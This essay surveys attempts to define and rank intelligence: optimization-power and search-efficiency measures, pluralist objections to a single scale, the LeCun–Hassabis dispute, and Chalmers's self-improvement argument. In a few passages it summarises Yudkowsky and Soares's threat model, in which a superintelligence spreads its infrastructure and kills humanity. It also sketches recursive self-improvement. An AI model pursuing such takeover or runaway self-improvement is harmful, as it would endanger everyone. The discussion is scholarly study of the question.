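Yudkowsky's answer is to attribute preferences to a system only if they help predict its behavior enough to justify the added complexity of describing them. Someone playing against Deep Blue could much more easily predict that it would win than which moves it would make. But there is no point in saying that a coin "wants" to land heads if we can predict the result just as well by saying that it always lands heads.

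AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy built this cost into a measure of her own, called goal-directed intelligence. It applies to a policy, a complete rule for how to act in every situation. Choose a goal and a set of beliefs about the world, and find the shortest program that would, according to those beliefs, achieve the goal at least as well as the policy. Then calculate, in bits:

g = length of that program − length of the goal's description − cost of the beliefs

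The penalty for the beliefs is how far they depart, in bits, from a standard starting point that favours simple worlds. The policy's score is the highest g that any choice of goal and beliefs gives. For example, if the goal takes 100 bits to describe, the penalty for the beliefs is 50 bits and the shortest program takes 1,000 bits, then g is 1,000 − 100 − 50 = 850. The rock scores close to zero because "do nothing" is a very short program. Choosing the goal "behave exactly as this system behaves" doesn't raise the score, since describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour. Kosoy notes that for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, with policies as the outcomes and simpler policies counting for more.

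Her measure is also less sensitive to the reference machine than universal intelligence is. Changing the machine changes g by at most a constant, because program lengths enter the formula directly and not as exponents. A constant of 200 bits could reverse a gap of 100 bits but not one of 1,000. However, no program can calculate g in general. Perfect chess would also score very low, since a short program could in principle play it by working through every possible game. Another version of the measure also counts computing time and memory, so someone has to decide how heavily to weight them.

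*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives algorithms for computing a related measure. Users have to supply the goal, a class of candidate goals, or a set of variables the goal might concern.

A ranking of outcomes also leaves out how much better one is than another. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a system that gets the second best of three outcomes scores 0.6 bits whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. One attempted fix accounts for the size of the differences, but it makes the score depend on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

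### Time and resources

With unlimited time, exhaustive search gets the highest score because it tries every possibility and finds the best one. Wealth and power can also let people achieve unlikely goals, and one reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what distinguishes them from optimization power.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it used, and calls intelligence "efficient optimization". Comparing a person with a computer this way requires deciding how much electricity counts as equal to an hour of human thought. A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* adds that what counts as a resource depends on the system's goal, because using something up is a loss only if it could have served another purpose.

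Dividing bits by the number of tries can also rank a skilled searcher below a random guesser. A single random guess scores about 1.4 bits on average, while a skilled searcher that hits a 20-bit target after 100 tries scores only 0.2 bits per try. A better measure is how many tries blind search would need to get the same result. Blind search needs about a million tries to hit a 20-bit target, so the skilled searcher is about 10,000 times as efficient, while the guesser is no more efficient than blind search.

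Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use a ratio of this kind to compare living things:

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of blind search ÷ cost to the organism)

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and each additional point means ten times the efficiency. The first example is an amoeba following a chemical trail to food about ten cell lengths away. An amoeba wandering at random would take four to six hours to reach the food, while a real one takes about 100 seconds. Its search efficiency is therefore about 2.2.

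Their second example is a flatworm. When experimenters put flatworms in a barium solution, most lost their heads within three days, but by day 37 they had grown new heads that could tolerate barium. The activity of about 2,700 gene transcripts had changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance required the right combination of ten of these. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. If 100,000 cells each tried a new one every 30 hours, testing them all would take around 10²⁰ years. The worm's search efficiency is about 21.

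The flatworm therefore seems to outscore the amoeba by nearly nineteen orders of magnitude. But nobody measured how many genes had to change together, and the result depends heavily on that number. With five genes instead of ten, the flatworm's score falls to about 8.6. With two, the blind search would take about 45 days, and the flatworm's score would drop to 0.1, below the amoeba's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin describe ten as a very conservative assumption, and they admit that their measure is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search used for comparison. In their example of a small brain circuit, a random search could run through connection strengths, firing rates or exact sequences of signals, and each choice would change the score. They see it as an advantage that researchers have to state such choices openly. This does make disagreements easier to find, but two researchers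 who state different choices can still rank the same organisms differently.

### A virus particle and its lineage

Yudkowsky also applies his idea to evolution in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He treats human intelligence and natural selection as processes that hit small targets, with selection "preferring" whatever copies itself more efficiently.

Consider an imaginary virus with a genome of 10,000 letters that can resist a drug only if it has three particular changes. Each letter can change into any of three others, so there are about 4.5 trillion ways to make three changes. Finding the right one is worth about 42 bits.

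A single virus particle drifts until it breaks down or meets a cell it can enter. It doesn't search for or compare alternatives. If copying errors happen to give one particle all three changes, its genome is very unusual, but the particle did no more to bring this about than a lottery winner did to make the winning number come up.

A lineage of such particles can do much better than blind search. Suppose each change gives a little resistance by itself. Particles with one of the changes then leave more copies when the drug is present, so the next change is likely to arise in a particle that already has the first. Each step takes at most about 30,000 new variants on average, so all three take fewer than 100,000, compared with trillions for blind search. If we ignore the time each change takes to spread, the search efficiency is nearly 8. But if the changes help only when all three are present,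 selection can't favor particles with just one or two of them, and the lineage does no better than blind search.

So whether a virus is a powerful optimizer depends on whether "a virus" means the particle or the lineage. Chis-Ciure and Levin make a similar point about bodies, whose parts may seem to follow only simple physical rules while the whole solves problems. Yudkowsky applies the distinction to animals. What a cat learns is lost when it dies, so for most of the history of life, he writes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, animal brains were "pieces but not players" in evolution's search.

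The same question arises about people. In a reply to a reader of *Optimization*, Yudkowsky remarks that producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. The claim that an AI system is a better optimizer than humans could be true if "humans" means any single engineer, but false if it means the civilisation that trained the engineers.

### Does evolution optimize anything?

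Some writers deny that evolution optimizes anything, because in everyday language optimizing something means trying to improve it, and in evolution nobody is trying. *Intelligence or Evolution?* uses this distinction to separate two explanations of how the future might turn out, based on whether someone was trying to produce the outcome.

Applying this measure to evolution can also be circular. If selection's "preference" is defined as whatever survives, every surviving population has hit its target by definition. Sometimes there is no consistent preference to measure, because gene variant A may displace B, B may displace C, and C may displace A. Yudkowsky accepts that a process that cycles in this way is not optimizing, and he considers it only approximately true that evolution is an optimizer.

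*Search Without a Searcher* defends the description by pointing out that a search procedure in computer science needs no intentions, only a set of alternatives, rules for what to examine next and a way to evaluate what it finds. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly defines optimization as movement up an ordering, and reserves "agent" for systems that weigh uncertain outcomes against each other. By these definitions, natural selection can optimize without being an agent.

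Stating the ordering of outcomes in advance can answer the charge of circularity. For example, a viral lineage can miss the target "copies itself faster in the presence of this drug", and many lineages die out. If a lineage hits the target much faster than blind search would, that is a real achievement that can be measured. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding or aims can accept this and still deny that the lineage is intelligent.

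### Comparing evolution with human design

Another objection is that optimization power comes in different types, which no single number can capture. On this view, evolution and human design are too different for either to be the better optimizer overall. Evolution produced birds and mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy), and people produced aeroplanes and batteries. Evolution tests huge numbers of variants in parallel over very long periods. Its products work under many conditions at once, though producing them required no understanding of why they work. People can keep track of only a few variables at a time, but once they understand a principle they can apply it on a much larger scale.

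This is a good objection to an overall ranking, but evolution and engineers can still be compared on a shared target. Yudkowsky compares their speed in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, where he writes that human programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while natural selection needs millions of years for a complex new design. In *Optimization* he calls evolution "stupid by human standards" because it uses so much more time and material, though he admits that people can't yet build a butterfly.

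On a shared target, the problem of the baseline disappears. The difference between two search efficiencies is

log₁₀(blind ÷ A's cost) − log₁₀(blind ÷ B's cost) = log₁₀(B's cost ÷ A's cost)

Because A and B solved the same problem, the amount of work blind search would need cancels out, so we can compare them even if nobody knows that amount. It doesn't cancel for the amoeba and the flatworm, which solved different problems.

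A fair comparison of evolution and engineers still has to account for what each started with. Evolution started without any designers, whereas engineers start with brains that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and with birds to copy. If engineers reach a target using less of every resource, they are better at it however the resources are weighted. If they use less time but more energy, the result may depend on how much weight each resource gets.

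Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, is "efficient cross-domain optimization", so success on one target is not enough. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can do the other's job. People can learn to build many kinds of things, so he considers them more general optimizers than either animal. Evolution is harder to rank against people because its range is also enormous. If engineers are better at making calculating machines and evolution is better at making butterflies, an overall ranking depends on how much each domain counts, which Yudkowsky's definition does not specify.

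## The case that no single ranking is more than a choice

Pluralists think that no fact determines how much butterflies should count against calculating machines, and that every overall ranking of very different systems has the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the fullest recent argument for this view. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and a system's intelligence is more general the more kinds of goals and environments it can handle. Legg and Hutter's definition is similar, but they also assign each environment a weight, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that any set of weights is the right one.

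### Building a rival score

Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask the reader to imagine scoring general intelligence with a list of task types, a weighting and a rule for combining the results. Suppose one such model, Model X, gives a system a score of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

Vision shows why ranking intelligence involves choices. Picking out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to reproduce it. A ranking could leave vision out, but it would then ignore a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on. If vision is included, someone has to decide how much it counts compared with verbal puzzles. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that vision and solving verbal puzzles belong to a single capacity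 whose structure could settle how to weight them.

Weighing knowledge against reasoning raises the same difficulty. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid intelligence, which is flexible reasoning about new problems. One system might know a lot but reason poorly about new problems, while another reasons well but knows little. Which one ranks higher depends on whether the model used to rank them gives more weight to knowledge or to reasoning.

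Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it arguably unprincipled to base the weights on the tasks that humans care about. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they are bad at spelling, so the standard could be apes instead. Humans also have blind spots, such as a very limited working memory and slow arithmetic, and their plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or at the center of a star. A language model on a server in the desert with no power supply can't do anything either, but counting that against its intelligence would be like a dolphin faulting a person for poor skills in the sea.

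This objection is effective against a ranking that claims to be independent of any purpose. It is weaker when an employer wants to know whether a machine can replace an accountant, since the employer has a good reason to give accounting a lot of weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow such comparisons, because they describe general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments "of interest".

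The choice of weights would also matter less if all the abilities came from one underlying capacity. People who are good at mathematics are more likely to be good at writing, and Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* uses such correlations to defend intelligence as a coherent concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are unsure that such a capacity exists even in humans. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are predisposed to several more specific intellectual operations. They add that even if IQ tests do track something broader in humans, a language model with an above-average score may lack the abilities that usually accompany that score in people.

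### Familiar, strange and savant intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar to the extent that it resembles ours. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works the same way. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, measures only outward familiarity in speech. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses in most respects. AI is the strangest intelligence we have encountered so far, because it shares no evolutionary history with us and its makers chose its goals.

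A strange intelligence may combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that hardly any person would make. Researchers can make an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for people to notice. In experiments published in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see, although some critics had concluded from such errors that the programs never learned the concepts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

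They also suggest that critics who dismiss a classifier over one absurd error probably assume a single scale of intelligence. This isn't quite fair to defenders of a single scale, since a psychologist who sums up a person's abilities in one number still expects clever people to get some easy questions wrong. The example is better evidence against judging a strange system by the few errors that look stupid to us.

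The philosopher Susan Schneider had already proposed a category for systems with such uneven abilities. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel report, she uses "hyperintelligent" both for superintelligences and for savant systems, which far exceed humans in some domains and fall well below them in others. She puts chatbots in the savant category. To behave just like a human, they would have to improve at what they do badly and get worse at what they do too well. She therefore warns that people who wait for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is coming may be caught off guard.

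Someone who believes in a single scale can accept this warning. On such a scale, a system that goes from below human level to above it must pass through human level, but it could do so with a very unhuman mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit has passed the three-quarters mark, though not always by the same path. They themselves object that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

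They have reservations about the word "savant", which comes from a label that many autistic people dislike. Writers have often used the label to stereotype autistic people, and it implies that an unusual pattern of abilities is a medical oddity.

### What realists and pluralists disagree about

Oldenburg and colleagues describe realists as believing that a single computational process makes any system intelligent, and that scientists can discover it. Pluralists deny both claims. Researchers often hold one view or the other without saying so. They can also mix the two, for example by believing in the single process but testing each ability separately because nobody has a good universal test.

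One example is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which direction it has travelled. In a forest, navigating by landmarks would work much better. A realist can say that ants and people both solve the problem of path planning under uncertainty, but by different methods. The pluralist replies that observers impose this description on the ant. On this view, an animal's problem depends on its body and surroundings, so the ant and the person never face the same one.

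That position is more radical than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's, since they accept that machines outperform people at particular tasks. It also seems too strong. A chess program and a grandmaster choose their moves in very different ways, but the rules of chess still determine who won. We could also let an ant and a person wander away from a starting point and measure how directly each returns. The pluralist is more convincing about what such results mean. A language model that gets a sum right may not be doing arithmetic the way a person does, so we can't assume that it has the other abilities we would expect of a person who got it right.

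According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to prefer general-purpose models and benchmarks that combine scores from many domains, whereas pluralists prefer specialised models and separate tests. The two camps also disagree about why larger models trained on more data do better. A well-known 2023 paper on GPT-4 took the model's success in many domains as a sign of an early, incomplete AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had criticised such claims in 2021, borrowing a joke that likened them to saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. When a model fails, realists usually expect more training or better engineering to help, while pluralists are more likely to see a basic mismatch with human thinking.

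Oldenburg and colleagues associate realism with the fear of a superintelligence that generally surpasses people, and with the search for universal methods of controlling it. Pluralists worry more about harms in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation. Realists tend to favor regulating AI by its general capabilities, and pluralists by its uses. Oldenburg and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of regulation by use, although the Act also has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

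Many researchers worry about both kinds of risk, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge, and neither worry follows from a theory of intelligence. Suppose a system is far better than any person at breaking into computers and at persuading people, but very bad at folding laundry. A pluralist could refuse to call it more intelligent than humans and still have good reason to fear it. Oldenburg and colleagues do raise a difficulty for pluralists, who need a way to tell whether a machine will become dangerous if we can't assess it by measures that make sense to us. Testing the dangerous abilities one at a time would help and doesn't require an overall ranking.

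### Earlier arguments against a single scale

In 2017 Kevin Kelly, a technology writer at *Wired*, published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* on his site, The Technium. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. If it had only one, he argues, we should be able to rank animals such as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla from least to most intelligent, but there is no scientific evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He expects that machines, too, will outdo us in particular abilities. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), he had already written that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from us.

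Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish at the bottom and humans at the top. Biologists have abandoned that ladder, he says, because every living species has an equally long history of successful reproduction, so bacteria are as highly evolved as people. But an equally long history doesn't make species equal in other ways. Giraffes, for example, are taller than mice. Kelly's eight animals are better evidence, although we may be able to rank some of the pairs even if we can't put all eight in order.

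A post in The New Atlantis agrees with Kelly and says that whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is the most intelligent is "not really a meaningful question". Dogs notice human gestures and tones of voice that chimpanzees miss, but crows are much better with tools. The post also gives a moral reason to distrust a single scale. People have used such scales to rank human worth, and eugenicists used them to argue for forced sterilisation. The post accepts that there is no logical link between having a single scale and using it in these ways, so this history is a reason to use a scale carefully but doesn't show that the scale is meaningless.

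The economist Robin Hanson compared intelligence with "betterness" in a 2011 post called "The Betterness Explosion". A reader's comment on his blog, Overcoming Bias, quotes him as saying that a comprehensive theory of intelligence is pretty much a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but "are unlikely to add great power". If he is right, "more intelligent" may mean little more than "better at various things", and there may be no single thing to increase.

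The reader objects that no single thing makes a cup of tea, a car and a girlfriend better, whereas many kinds of intelligent behavior might depend on the same mechanisms. That is reasonable, though research would have to show whether such mechanisms exist. If they do, improving them in one system might make it better than its old version at everything. But it wouldn't follow that we could rank two systems that work by different mechanisms.

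Another old claim is that "intelligent" is only a label for whatever machines can't yet do. The computer scientist John McCarthy is supposed to have said, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of chess, which people regarded as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. But the label can change without changing how humans and machines compare. A man may count as tall among jockeys and short among basketball players, but he is taller than his brother either way. The comparison would change if people gave chess less weight because machines had become good at it. A program could then fall below humans in the overall ranking without playing any worse.

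### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both of them. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough lines of play in memory.

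Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the human brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He said such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess.

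Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

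Hassabis's sense of "general" can't be used to rank systems. With unlimited time and memory, an old desktop computer could carry out any computation, so it would be as general as a brain or the latest AI model. Kelly similarly wrote in 2017 that different kinds of computing are equivalent only if we ignore time. The differences that matter for a ranking are in speed, memory and the amount of data a system needs, and one system may be ahead on some of these and behind on others.

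LeCun's position also allows comparisons, since saying that people are bad at chess ranks them below machines at chess. In a later statement reported by The Decoder, he suggested that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training. In the terms Chilson and Schwitzgebel use, he is giving nearly all the weight to fluid rather than crystallized intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January, despite their dispute, both men said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

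### From arbitrary scores to unrankable pairs

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a good case that no exact score for general intelligence is the right one, but the claim that no two systems can be ranked is much stronger. Suppose a strict examiner gives three essays 40, 35 and 20 marks, and a lenient one gives the same essays 90, 80 and 50. They give every essay a different mark but put the essays in the same order. A third examiner, who cares more about style, might put the second essay first. The order of the first two would then depend on the examiner, but all three examiners would still put the third essay last.

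According to the argument about Models X and Y, every plausible model has a plausible rival with very different results. Showing that no pair of systems can be ranked would also require that, for every pair, one plausible model ranks the first system higher and another ranks the second higher. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't argue that this holds for every pair, and one of their remarks counts against it. They say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Since they define general intelligence by the breadth of goals and environments a system can handle, this comes close to saying that a person has more general intelligence than a chess machine.

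The premise holds for people and an advanced AI system only if people remain better at something. Several pluralists predict that they will. Kelly writes that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built differently from brains. These are forecasts about technology, and better machines could prove them wrong. If a machine did surpass people at everything, it would rank above them however the abilities were weighted.

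Goldfeder and colleagues offer a more theoretical reason to expect trade-offs. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method is best for every problem, and argue that a system with limited resources does better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. But the theorem concerns all possible problems, including countless ones that neither people nor machines will face, so it doesn't prevent a machine from beating people at every human task. The argument about resources shows that a specialist should beat a generalist with the same resources, but an AI system might have far more resources than a person.

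Goldfeder and colleagues even assume, in their own goal for AI research, that trade-offs with humans can be overcome. They want systems that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and propose to measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. A system that reached this goal could learn to beat people at anything they do, although it might need separate specialised modules and might not have all the skills at once. Comparing two such systems with each other would be harder. One might learn languages faster and the other surgery, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are important.

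Even if people remain better at something, that changes the result only if a plausible model gives it enough weight. Suppose an AI system scores 90 out of 100 at everything except folding laundry, where it scores 1, and a person scores 61 at laundry and 50 at everything else. With a weighted sum, the person comes out ahead only if laundry counts for more than 40 per cent of the total. With a weighted geometric mean, which is more sensitive to very low scores, about 13 per cent is enough. Few people would give laundry even that much weight. But someone who beat the machine only at looking after children, or at noticing their own mistakes, might have a better case.

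The answer therefore depends heavily on which models count as plausible, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel give no test for this. If every positive weighting is allowed, a single remaining human advantage makes the overall ranking a matter of choice. But if only moderate weightings are allowed, a machine could have several weaknesses and still rank higher under all of them. Someone who believes in superintelligence can therefore give up exact scores and argue that a large enough gap would survive any reasonable choice of weights.

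## The case that a large enough gap needs no exact scale

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares take this position on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which they argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. On the page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they answer that it isn't, meaning that a single number can't express it. They also accept that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and there is still a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees. They think a similar gap could open up between machines and humans.

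### Chimpanzees and forest fires

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that in thirty years humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. They attribute this to something that human brains can do and chimpanzee brains can't. The same difference lets people farm, write novels, develop drugs and run military campaigns. They use "intelligence" as a label for this difference, which they say nobody understands well yet.

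The example doesn't depend on how much weight chemistry gets compared with farming, since chimpanzees do neither. Chimpanzees may beat people at something, as squirrels do at remembering where they hid acorns. Someone who gave nearly all the weight to finding ripe fruit in a forest might rank the chimpanzee higher, but hardly anyone would accept that as a measure of intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they know any chemistry. If machines covered the Earth with their own infrastructure and boiled the oceans with waste heat, we would die even if nobody had defined "intelligence". The comparison shows why we shouldn't ignore the danger until we have a precise definition. But it doesn't help us decide whether a machine is more intelligent than people, because a fire can kill without being intelligent.

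### Judging a system by what it can do

Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to refer to capabilities, not the inner processes that produce them. They imagine an AI that does world-class science thousands of times faster than the best scientists, but reaches its conclusions in a very different way. Some definitions would not count this AI as truly intelligent, but its effect on the world would be just as large.

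The capabilities they mean are predicting the world and steering it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, objects that this builds their conclusion into their premise, because if intelligence includes steering, any sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. A system might therefore predict better than people but steer worse, and the simplest solution is to compare systems on each ability separately.

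Prediction is easier to score than steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a standard method that uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster loses one point if that probability was one half and two points if it was one quarter. Anyone can check who did better on a given list of questions. But if one forecaster is better at weather and the other at elections, the winner may depend on how many questions of each kind the list includes.

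### Chalmers's argument without "intelligence"

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tries to do without the word "intelligence", but he starts with a version of Good's argument that uses it. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++. He admits that these terms make sense only if there is such a thing as intelligence and we can compare systems by it.

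His second version replaces intelligence with two capacities. G is one that systems can use to build successors with more of it, such as programming ability. H is any capacity we care about, such as some particular kind of reasoning. The argument has three premises:

1. People can build a system that has more G than they have.
2. Among that system and its successors, an increase in G always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G.
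3. A large enough increase in G brings any given level of H.

G and H will therefore both rise far above human levels, unless something stops the systems from using their abilities to build successors. That could be a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

Chalmers also states the argument formally. Let G(a) be system a's score for G, and let G′(a) be the highest score of any system that a could build. The first premise is that G′ is greater than G for humans. The second is that whenever G(a) > G(b),

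G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

Suppose people build a machine with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. The best system this machine can build must then have at least δ times as much G as the best system people can build. The machine can therefore build a successor with at least δ times its own G, the successor can do the same, and so on. G is more than a hundred times the human level after seven generations if δ is 2, and after 49 if δ is 1.1.

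The third premise is weaker, since it requires only that for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system reaches it. Chalmers notes that all three premises need to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as the conclusion requires. G doesn't have to produce H directly, as long as it produces the ability to build systems with H. For example, a skilled designer may not be any happier than a poor one, but it might be better at creating happy systems.

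### Where the comparisons come back

The first premise compares machines with people on only one capacity, G. If G is programming ability, we can give both the same problems and see who solves more. This is much easier than comparing intelligence, although programming itself involves several skills, such as writing code and finding out what the customer wants, which might need weighting.

The second premise requires a scale because it compares ratios. Suppose each machine can build one with twice its own score, so that successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16. The second machine scores twice as high as the first, and its best successor also scores twice as high as the first one's (8 against 4), so the premise holds. Now score the same machines by the number of doublings, as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second machine still scores twice as high as the first, but its best successor scores only one and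 a half times as high as the first one's (3 against 2), so the premise fails.

Chalmers saw this problem in his first version and replied that the argument should use only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. Another solution is to describe what the later machines could do. "The seventh machine writes in an hour what takes a thousand programmers a year" is a large claim, but it has a definite meaning on either scale.

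Chalmers calls the second premise a proportionality thesis and considers it the crucial assumption. It fails if returns diminish. If the first generation gains 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers and Bostrom fail to defend them.

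The third premise connects programming ability with anything like "smarter than humans". It covers one capacity at a time, so the argument has to establish it separately for science, persuasion, strategy and everything else on the list. If a machine surpassed people at all of these, nobody would need to decide how much each one counts. But Chalmers says it is an open question how strongly such capacities correlate, and that correlations found in humans may not hold in machines. His argument therefore replaces one comparison of intelligence with many smaller comparisons and a claim that they will all have the same result.

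The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter a great deal. This is a reasonable defence of his conclusion, but in making it he accepts that the choice of capacities depends on human interests.

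### Davis on treating intelligence as one quantity

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single, potentially infinite quantity and writes differential equations for its growth. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thought important parts of the argument depended on it, especially the claim that machines would move quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. He pointed out that we have no useful measure of intelligence across animals, or even a definition, so we don't know how it relates to brain size.

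The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015). According to MIRI, the equations are only a toy model, and Bostrom himself wrote that one could use a profile of many abilities instead of a single number. MIRI quotes Chalmers's version of the argument, which it finds more plausible than Bostrom's, and breaks the dispute into five questions. Most are about particular abilities, such as whether improvements in a machine's programming ability will speed up further improvements, and whether its other abilities will improve too.

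MIRI is right that the direction of progress doesn't require a single quantity, but Davis's main concern was the speed of progress. A curve of rising intelligence does need a scale, but we can also state speed as the time between two achievements. For example, we could ask how much time will pass between one machine first matching the best programmers and another doing a software company's yearly work in a day. MIRI similarly asks whether it would take decades, months or hours to get from a machine's first self-reinforcing improvements to superintelligence. The chimpanzee example doesn't help answer this question, because it shows the size of a gap but not how quickly another might open.

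### Kruel's charge of vagueness

Alexander Kruel, writing on the forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, argues in *The Futility of Intelligence* that the word "intelligence" often explains nothing. He suggests deleting it from any sentence that uses it as an explanation. "The AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" then becomes "the AI will invent nanotechnology". He thinks nothing is lost, and that replacing "intelligence" with "magic" makes no difference either.

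A commenter called Yvain answered that the word "intelligent" does rule some things out. If we say that a cheetah won a race because it was fast, we imply that it didn't have a head start. If we say that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent, we imply that he didn't just have more men or better guns.

Another commenter pointed out that such an explanation can be hard to check. A general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row may be a genius, but one in sixteen ordinary generals would do the same by luck. Suppose a genius always wins. If half of all generals are geniuses, about 94 per cent of those with four straight wins are too. If only one general in a hundred is a genius, the figure is about 14 per cent. Yvain replied that the gap between people and other animals is much too wide for luck to explain, since a dog would be a terrible general even if someone read Clausewitz's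 *On War* to it.

In *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, Kruel argued more precisely that a concept as vague as intelligence can't be used to estimate how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how large it would be. He compared using the concept this way to how the writers of *Star Trek* put the word "tech" into a script whenever a plot needed a solution, and left consultants to fill in the jargon later.

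Kruel is right that we can't work out from "far more intelligent than humans" whether a machine could win a war against them, or in how many days. But a vague claim can still be true and useful. MIRI imagines a Sumerian merchant five thousand years ago who sees that writing helps people collect good ideas, and predicts that society's "knowledge level" will rise faster and faster. He couldn't have predicted printing or vaccines, and "knowledge level" has no unit, but he would have been closer to the truth than someone who expected nothing to change.

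### Grace on the source of human success

Katja Grace, founder of the research project AI Impacts, questions what the chimpanzee example shows. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from discoveries that other people shared and passed down over many generations, and from better ways of working together. Grace concludes that human-level intelligence by itself achieves almost nothing.

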